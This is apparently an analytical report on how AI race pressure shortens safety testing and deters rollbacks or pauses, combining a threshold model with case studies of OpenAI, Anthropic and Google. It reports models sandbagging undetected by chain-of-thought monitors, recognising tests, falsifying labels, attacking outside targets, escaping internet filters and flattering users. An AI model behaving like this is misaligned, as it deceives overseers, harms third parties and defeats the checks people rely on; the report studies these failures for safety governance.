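When one laboratory holds back alone, it helps much less than the common rule does, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads the others to slow down, and all the firms can end up better off.

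### Two decisions by one developer

None of these models includes the option to withdraw a system already in use. A simpler calculation for a single developer can include that decision, but it has to take rivals' behaviour as given. The numbers below are illustrative.

The developer has a lead worth V. Each week of delay costs it a week's profit, π, and a probability h of losing the lead. If the model is misaligned and stays in use, it does harm L. The developer bears a share s of this, so its own loss is sL. Its belief that the model is misaligned, as a probability, is b. If there is a flaw, another week of testing finds it with probability d. Testing for another week is then worthwhile if

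d × b × sL > π + hV

Once the model is in use, suppose that investigating a problem means taking it offline for two weeks, and that doing so averts the whole loss. The developer should stop the model if

b × sL > 2π + 2hV

Here race pressure R is hV and does not include π.

Let π = 1, V = 50 and sL = 90, all in billions of dollars, and let d = 0.2. The value of h is 2 per cent with a distant rival, 15 per cent with a close one, and zero if all the rivals stop at the same time.

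| | All stop together (h = 0) | Distant rival (h = 2%) | Close rival (h = 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a week's delay | $1 billion | $2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Test another week if b exceeds | 5.6% | 11% | 47% |
| Stop a deployed model if b exceeds | 2.2% | 4.4% | 18.9% |

Both thresholds are 4.25 times higher with a close rival than with a distant one, because both are proportional to the same weekly cost. With a distant rival, a developer that thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that its model is misaligned would test for another week before release, or stop the model if it had already been released, but with a close rival it would do neither.

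The testing threshold also determines how long testing lasts. Suppose the developer initially sees a 30 per cent chance that its model is misaligned, and reconsiders every week. Each week of clean tests lowers its estimate. If its rivals all wait, it releases after nine clean weeks, and the probability that it releases a misaligned model is about 4 per cent. With a distant rival, it releases after six clean weeks, and the probability is about 8 per cent. With a close rival, it runs no extra tests, and the probability remains 30 per cent.

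After release, a developer with a higher threshold stops later, because the evidence takes time to build up. Suppose b has fallen to 2 per cent after months of trouble-free use, and warning signs then appear, each doubling the odds that the model is misaligned. The developer stops after one warning if its rivals stop too, after two if they are distant, and after four if one is close. A model that can copy itself to other machines, as in the antiviral story, might do so between the second warning and the fourth.

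Removing the rivals would not make the developer as careful as the public might want. If it bears a tenth of the harm, L is 900, and a developer that bore all of it would keep testing until b fell to about 0.6 per cent, even with no race. As in Gan's distinction, rivalry makes the developer lose more by delaying, but the developer leaves harm to other people out of its calculation with or without rivals.

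### Where the thresholds can mislead

Taken literally, the two rules conflict. With a distant rival, the developer releases the model once b falls to about 10 per cent, but the stopping threshold is 4.4 per cent, so it would have to withdraw the model the same day. The conflict arises because the stopping rule assumes that two weeks offline avert the whole loss, while two weeks of ordinary testing find a flaw only 36 per cent of the time. That assumption is reasonable only after a warning, when engineers know where to look. If a stop worked no better than two weeks of ordinary testing, the stopping threshold would be 12 per cent with a distant rival and 52 per cent with a close one.

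Race pressure can also change one decision about a model without changing the other. A close rival changes the testing decision if b is between 11 and 47 per cent, and the stopping decision if b is between 4.4 and 18.9 per cent, so it changes both only between 11 and 18.9 per cent. At 30 per cent, a developer under pressure would skip the extra week of testing but would still withdraw the model when a clear warning came. A developer is more likely to both rush the release and hesitate to withdraw the model if b drops after release and before the first warning, for instance because the company has got used to a model that seems to work.

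Damage to reputation may matter more when a rival is close. Suppose the developer would also lose its whole lead after a public failure if the rival is close, but would lose nothing extra if the rival is distant. With a close rival, its potential loss then rises from 90 to 140, and the stopping threshold falls from 18.9 to 12 per cent, which is still well above the 4.4 per cent for a distant rival.

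For a smaller fault, a close rival instead makes the developer stop earlier. If the direct loss is 10 instead of 90, the developer stops at 28 per cent with a close rival and at 40 per cent with a distant one. A company that quickly withdraws an embarrassing product may therefore be responding sensibly to competition, and might still hesitate over an unlikely but catastrophic flaw.

Legal liability raises s, the share of the harm that the developer bears. Doubling sL to 180 halves every threshold. When the rival is close, the thresholds fall to 24 per cent for testing and 9 per cent for stopping. A close rival still multiplies each threshold by 4.25. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

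To get round that ceiling, Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so the cost would not cancel. In his equations, a deposit of 2D delays deployment until it is worthwhile for both states together. He concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

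The equations may overstate the necessary deposit, because in them a developer loses it only if the system proves misaligned, while under the proposal a developer loses it after any uncertified deployment. Under the proposal's rule, the necessary deposit is 2(1 − a)D, which is 80 instead of 400 in the earlier example.

A developer loses much less by stopping if it can return to a good earlier version. If doing so preserves four fifths of the profit and prevents four fifths of the expected loss to rivals, the stopping threshold with a close rival drops from 18.9 to 3.8 per cent, which is lower than the threshold for a developer with a distant rival and no earlier version. However, a developer that counts on an easy rollback may test less. If it expects a later rollback to avert half the loss, its testing threshold with a close rival rises from 47 to 94 per cent. Then p rises while q falls,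 which weakens the coupling.

A large margin has nearly the same effect as having no rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes full precautions once it is far enough ahead. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the leader races to a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Tan expects a leader to return to an ordinary cost-benefit calculation as long as it can verify that its rival is far behind. The leader has to know that its margin is large, because h depends on what the leader believes.

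The margin restrains the trailing developer less than it restrains the leader. Tan warns that a state may rush out an unsafe system first if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. A leader's caution therefore lowers the risk from its own model, but another developer might still deploy a misaligned one.

Both rules also assume that developers weigh the possible harm against what they would lose by delaying. In an experiment on development races, Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum private risk across three treatments. Participants' unsafe choices followed their position in the race rather than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. In terms of the example, they responded to hV and hardly at all to sL. An AI company has lawyers, a board and more time to think than the participants had. But if its executives react similarly, increasing their liability would affect their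 decisions less than the thresholds imply, and reducing the chance that a rival overtakes them would affect their decisions more.

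## How deadlines shorten evaluation and loosen release conditions

A developer with a launch date can test a model for fewer days, or release it on weaker evidence or with weaker safeguards. Either choice raises p. The effect of losing a week of testing depends on what the testers would have done that week, because more computers speed up some parts of an evaluation but barely speed up others.

### What takes time in an evaluation

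Testers first have to find out what a model can do, which they call eliciting its capabilities. A model rarely shows its full ability on the first attempt, so testers may need to reword the task, give the model software tools, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or different tools might reveal more ability.

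Careless elicitation can reverse a test result. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, and a score above 80 per cent counts as a warning sign. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. A tester with time only for the raw score would have placed the model below the warning threshold.

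Extra computers can't shorten an evaluation whose steps must happen in order. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser without human help, and it first succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they set Astra to work on the official version, which took another 12 hours. The two runs took 41 hours, not counting the experts' own work, and the second couldn't have started before the first finished, however many computers were available. Automated searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) can be split across many chips. OpenAI estimates that one part of its search used 200,000 hours of chip time, which 10,000 chips could complete in 20 hours.

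People also have to check what the scores mean. In a test of protein design, OpenAI's staff read the records and found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that only one of the five candidates was right. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

Outside testers need time to learn how a system works before they can attack it well. If they find a fault, the developer has to fix it, and someone should then test the fixed version. Developers can easily skip this retest when the launch date is fixed. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly test whether the final configuration worked.

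A developer that is short of time can skip some capability tests by assuming that its model has the capability in question. OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology without waiting for further laboratory studies, although it says those studies might change that conclusion. This assumption requires some extra safeguards. Assuming that a model is misaligned would be far more burdensome, because the developer would have to withhold the model or closely supervise everything it did.

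### Why misalignment takes longer to find

A single success is enough to prove that a model can break into a browser, but well-behaved runs can't prove that it is aligned, however many there are, because the bad behaviour may be rare or may need a situation that nobody tried.

As models behave better, testers need more access to find the problems that remain. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester doing only 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of missing this. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a handful of runs would have exposed it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about three divided by its frequency, which is roughly 1,800 runs at Astra's rate and three million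 for a behaviour that appears once in a million runs.

This arithmetic also depends on the model behaving in tests as it would in use. Apollo Research warns that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave more safely in them. This is a particular problem in tests for deception, because a deceptive model that recognised the test would pass, just as an honest one would. In Apollo's samples, Astra mentioned that it was being tested 41 and 51 per cent of the time at its two highest effort settings, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the lower of those settings. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they had recognised the test and changed their behaviour because of it.

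With more time, testers can build tests that are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. Another model, asked to pick the real record from each pair of original and replay, chose the replay 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart. By OpenAI's count, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 10 per cent of these replays. Only the developer has such records, so outside testers cannot easily copy the method.

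Another approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found this less reliable with Astra than with Sol. When it told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide deliberate failure, but not that it tends to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to, in which case even a capability test would be accurate only if the model answered as well as it could.

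A developer also has less reason to run weaker tests. If models can detect tests, and this halves the chance that a week of testing finds a flaw, the testing threshold doubles and the developer stops testing sooner.

### Reports of shorter windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023 but was giving testers only days with o3, a newer model. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and had too few resources. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeats one current tester's view that developers should be getting more cautious as models improve. The Financial Times also quoted a former GPT-4 tester who said some of the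 model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a test of a few days would have missed them.

OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to see whether they could be made to help with biological weapons, but the same account reported that it had done so only with older, less capable ones. A former employee also objected that the company tested checkpoints, versions saved before training is complete, instead of the model it released.

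OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Most of the report's sources were anonymous, and it covered a single company. The two figures may also measure different things, because six months seems to be the length of the whole testing programme for GPT-4, while "days" describes the time individual testers had with o3. The report is good evidence that some testers felt rushed and blamed competition, but it does not show that testing as a whole shrank from six months to a week.

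*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) suggests that the problem continued after o3. Some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on each tester's use, so they reached their limits before they could do large tests. Under those conditions, a tester would struggle to complete the 1,800 runs in the example above. The article does not name the testers or give dates for particular models, but it covers more than one developer.

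### What testers could conclude about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, after judging it the first of its models to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI published the outside testers' findings and what limited their work, which makes this case better evidence than anonymous complaints.

Testers who measured capabilities got clear results. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 34 for Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, recorded its highest score so far on a virology test.

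Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. For two of them, it had fast access to a version whose chain of thought it could read. Apollo concluded that, because Astra was so aware of being tested and the testing period was so short, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. In April, by contrast, Apollo had been able to report that it found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

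AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often remarked that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell whether that was why it attacked. If it was, the test would be much weaker evidence of how Astra behaves towards real targets. A model's awareness of being tested can therefore make it look either worse or better than it is.

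AISI was still running experiments on this question when Astra came out. It published its account on 28 September, 25 days after the release, and reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. One of OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite result. OpenAI planted a vulnerable server next to a nearly impossible hacking task, and Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried to attack it. The two organisations used different set-ups, and more time before the release might have let them find out which difference explained the conflicting results.

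AISI also studied whether people could monitor Astra. It found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing down any reasoning, and that this could help Astra evade a monitor. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors this way. It also did not have time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, which is where monitoring matters most.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It bases the case for release largely on new monitoring of customers' use and on Astra being better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks. The comparison with Sol is useful, but Sol attacked the planted server more than half the time, so a model could be much better aligned than Sol and still be misaligned.

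Rodriguez (2026) says in a podcast episode on slowing AI down that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe. Only Apollo came close to saying this, and it was discussing how much weight to give its own results. AISI made a narrower point about monitoring. Neither group seems to have advised against the release.

It is also unclear how far a deadline was to blame for Apollo getting only three days. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for several weeks that summer to improve security and do more tests, so it could evidently delay when it chose to. Outside testers of alignment still got only a small part of the time.

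### Rules that depend on rivals

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Competitive pressure can loosen these requirements even if it doesn't shorten testing. Some frameworks allow for this in a competitor clause, which lets safeguards or pauses depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions:

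- it must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed;
- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The last condition does set a minimum, since OpenAI's safeguards would have to stay stronger than a careless rival's. But that minimum depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

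The third condition makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness may add little risk, because they need only one. But a second misaligned model is a separate source of danger. If each of two such models had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing both would nearly double the risk, to 9.75 per cent. OpenAI could honestly conclude that lowering its safeguards against misuse would change little, but it would be wrong to extend that argument to misalignment.

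In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company could still pause when it is far ahead, but a developer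 in that position might have waited without any policy.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone might lose its position for little gain in safety. In Gan's model, a laboratory that holds back alone reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. The argument is weaker if the danger comes from the company's own AI model, since a pause then removes that danger whatever rivals do.

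Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the broadest condition. Its February 2025 version presents its measures partly as recommendations to the whole industry and says the company's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Framework | What may depend on rivals | Effect on release | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | How strong the required safeguards are | Direct | Indirect, because weaker requirements give fewer reasons to stop |
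| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | Whether the company pauses development | Indirect, because development continues towards the next release | Direct |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Whether the company adopts the framework's measures | Direct | Direct, where those measures would require a halt |

For models at Astra's level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before deployment, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet those requirements. If it had lowered them, less of that work would have stopped. Loosening a single clause could therefore raise both p and q, by allowing the release of a model with weaker safeguards and by removing a reason to restrict it later.

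The clauses allow the companies to loosen their standards but do not require it. OpenAI justified Astra's release by citing its test results and safeguards, not a rival's actions. The wording is evidence that these companies expect competition to put pressure on them to loosen their rules, but it does not show that they have yet done so.

### Other reasons for short windows

OpenAI attributes its shorter testing to automation, and part of that explanation is convincing. The Decoder reported that the company's 2025 framework relies on automated tests alongside more detailed reviews. No team of people could have replayed 54,000 coding tasks by hand, and a search that once took testers weeks may now take a day. But automation helps less with repairs, laboratory studies or the work of an outside team that has only just received the model. Apollo and AISI also had modern tools, yet both listed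 limited time among the weaknesses of their results.

Developers now also release models more often, and a model that differs only slightly from a tested one should need less testing. This could justify a short testing period for a minor update, but hardly for Astra, which OpenAI itself calls a significant step up in cyber capability. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of ten models carries 10 per cent more risk than the one before, testers might approve each as about as safe as its predecessor, yet the last would carry 2.6 times the original risk.

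Cost is a third possible explanation. Harder tests use more computing power, and some need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. High costs are a better explanation for running fewer tests than for giving testers fewer days. They are also hard to separate from competition, because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers or train its next model.

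Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributes short testing windows and limited access mainly to the fact that access is voluntary. Testers see unreleased models only if companies let them, so they have to stay on good terms with those companies. His explanation fits Astra well, since OpenAI made weeks available for its own security work while Apollo got three days. It also suggests that public complaints understate the problem. But it explains why testers accept short windows better than why developers offer them. A developer with no rivals would lose little by giving testers another month, so voluntary access is probably most harmful when race pressure is also high. A legal right of access would strengthen the testers' position even if the race continued.

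Comparing testing windows with rivals' launch dates would help separate these explanations. If competition matters most, windows should shrink when a rival is about to launch and lengthen when none is close, whereas automation would shorten them in both cases. There are too few published figures to make this comparison.

The period just before public release may be the wrong one to measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use it widely. Such early tests would make a short window before release less worrying, if the developer does not rush them too. Customers are not yet waiting for the model at that point, but pressure could still come from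 a rival that may already be using its own latest system to build the next one.

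## Why developers hesitate to roll back, shut down or pause

A developer sometimes learns that a model is misaligned only after months of use. The resulting harm depends partly on what the developer can still do to the model and on the downsides of each option. O'Brien and colleagues call these options deployment corrections. Their framework covers models that customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, and much of its procedure comes from how security teams handle break-ins.

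### The range of corrections

The framework has five groups of corrections:

- restricting users, by blocking some people or admitting only an approved list;
- restricting frequency, for example by capping the number of requests an hour;
- restricting capabilities, by filtering answers or preventing the model from setting its own sub-goals;
- restricting uses, by banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from the web and other software;
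- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power or destroying it.

The milder corrections suit misuse better than misalignment. If a few customers are using a model to write malware, the developer can block them without affecting the others. But a misaligned model may be dangerous whoever is using it. In the antiviral story, the company cut off all but a few essential customers, and about 15 per cent of those customers' requests still got answers about biology. A developer that suspects misalignment may therefore have to consider the expensive corrections early.

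O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In the preparation stage, the developer decides which events will trigger which correction, who may order it when the executives are away, and what customers will use in the meantime. In one of their examples, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model.

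Next, in the monitoring stage, the developer repeats its tests on the deployed model, scans requests and answers automatically, and collects reports from users and journalists. Analysts sort real incidents from false alarms. In the execution stage, the developer contains the damage and then looks for the cause. Meanwhile, it alerts customers, governments and any other developers whose models might have the same fault. Follow-up includes finding out why testing missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to meet an extremely high standard before redeploying a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved.

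The preparation stage matters most for resisting race pressure, because a company can decide what would trigger a rollback, shutdown or pause before it knows what its rivals will be doing at the time. It can also give more people the authority to stop a deployment. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt it, and Amazon lets customer support staff remove a defective product from sale. An AI company could give its night team similar authority, though executives who feared losing customers could revoke it.

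### What discourages a developer from using them

Withdrawing a model can break the products that customers have built on it, which damages the developer's reputation. The developer loses sales during the outage, and some customers may switch permanently to a competitor. The withdrawal may also breach contracts that promise a minimum uptime or a quick repair. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into these contracts, since a company might otherwise bring back a model that is still dangerous in order to meet a repair deadline.

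A developer that withdraws a faulty model also cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same. They may keep selling similar models with similar faults. Even if they stop, developers of open models may soon reach the same capability, and the withdrawal would then improve safety less than it seemed to.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a mutual fund like those shipowners use to share large losses. A developer that had to withdraw a dangerous model would recover some of its losses. In the earlier worked example, however, a week's delay with a close rival costs $8.5 billion, of which only $1 billion is lost profit. If the fund repaid all the lost profit, the stopping threshold would fall only from 18.9 to 16.7 per cent. The rest of the cost is the chance of losing the lead, which would be much harder for a fund to price.

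Withdrawing a model also becomes more disruptive the longer it has been in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers could have come to depend on either by then, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on. A developer can therefore stop with the least disruption in the first few days, when it has had the least time to notice a subtle fault.

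### Unable or unwilling

A developer may fail to stop a misaligned model because it is unwilling or because it lacks the means. Removing race pressure would not immediately help a developer that lacks the means.

Monitoring is the most basic of these means. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found out only after its agents had broken into another company. Before then, OpenAI could hardly have hesitated to respond, because it did not know about the problem.

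More monitoring does not automatically solve this, because analysts who receive too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. Suppose software scans ten million conversations a day, ten of which show real misaligned behaviour. It flags nine of those ten, but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The analysts get about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 per cent are real. After a single alert, the probability the developer assigns to a real problem would still be well below the stopping threshold in the earlier example, even the threshold for a developer whose rivals all stop too.

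The developer may also have no safe model to fall back on, because earlier generations trained in much the same way may have the same fault. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a related problem. Anthropic warned investors that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or fix. For some customers, the only sound fallback may be ordinary software or human staff, which they need to have arranged in advance.

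Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses most of its options for withdrawing the model, and this can force other developers to withdraw theirs. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company's weights leak and it has no way to recall them. People use the leaked model to work out attacks on a different company's model. The second company cannot patch its filters fast enough, so it takes its own model off the market.

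A company's earlier decisions can also leave it unable to act. If it spent its money on speed instead of monitoring, it may be sincere when it later says that it could not have acted sooner. To tell whether it was unwilling to act during an incident, one has to know what it had noticed, when, and whether it still had a correction that would have worked. The incidents and delays of 2025 and 2026 provide some of this information.

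### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and rash plans. This was a mild case of misaligned deployment, since OpenAI had not intended the behaviour and rejected it after noticing it.

OpenAI explained the mistake a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the good test and trial results. It later called that the wrong decision.

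The response was much better. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

In this case OpenAI overrode a warning before release and then rolled the model back quickly, so a developer that is careless about p need not be slow to respond. But almost everything made the rollback easy. The previous version was sound and only a few days out of date, hardly anyone could have built a product around the new one, and the fault was embarrassing enough that keeping it would have driven customers away. Rolling back therefore barely weakened OpenAI's position against rivals. OpenAI's explanation was also about how it had weighed conflicting evidence, not about competition, so the case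 provides little evidence on whether race pressure hurried the release.

GPT-4o later became much harder to withdraw because customers had grown attached to it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, without anyone having to show that it was safe.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it was 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

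Several pauses followed. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August it said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting that run.

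On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that the 20 September escape triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

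Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI has not said how any of this affected its business, and the commercial signs are mixed. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, partly because Astra was impressive. OpenAI's pauses in August therefore do not seem to have hurt its competitive position much. Shelving GPT-6.1 may have hurt it more. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi judged it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

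### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had delayed a release for safety as early as February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He still chose to wait for more tests, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

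The delay of Claude Mythos lasted much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public, because attackers could use it to find and exploit unknown flaws in most of the world's important software. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, mainly so they could repair their systems first. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi considers the model the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer initially withheld from all public use.

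Amodei defended the decision in a post on X in October. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. The blog Tech Trenches gives the period as February to June and quotes his estimate that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

Safety may not have been Anthropic's only reason for delaying the public release of Mythos. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) suggests that the company was also short of computing power. Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from using Claude through certain outside agent programs, and its main website had been working only 98.73 per cent of the time over the previous 90 days. If the company could not have served Mythos to the public anyway, the delay cost it less than four months of sales. The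 case also concerns dangerous capability more than misalignment, since Anthropic said it was worried about what attackers would do with the model.

Over the summer, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

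On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

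Two other measures accompanied it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experimental rule that, for 14 days after a new frontier model is trained, bars Anthropic from using it to improve the capabilities of future models. This delays the kind of internal deployment that a racing company would value most. Safety work is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

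Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Anthropic therefore faced the risk that O'Brien and colleagues describe, of holding back while a competitor does not. One reader of StanislavKrym's post says that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI, though it may still have lost some to Google.

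### What a stop costs

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that thezvi gives, those models brought in roughly $1 billion a week. If the pretraining delay pushes the next launch back by six weeks, about $6 billion of sales will depend on customers staying with Anthropic's existing models for longer. Most probably will, so the actual loss should be much smaller unless a rival overtakes the company in the meantime.

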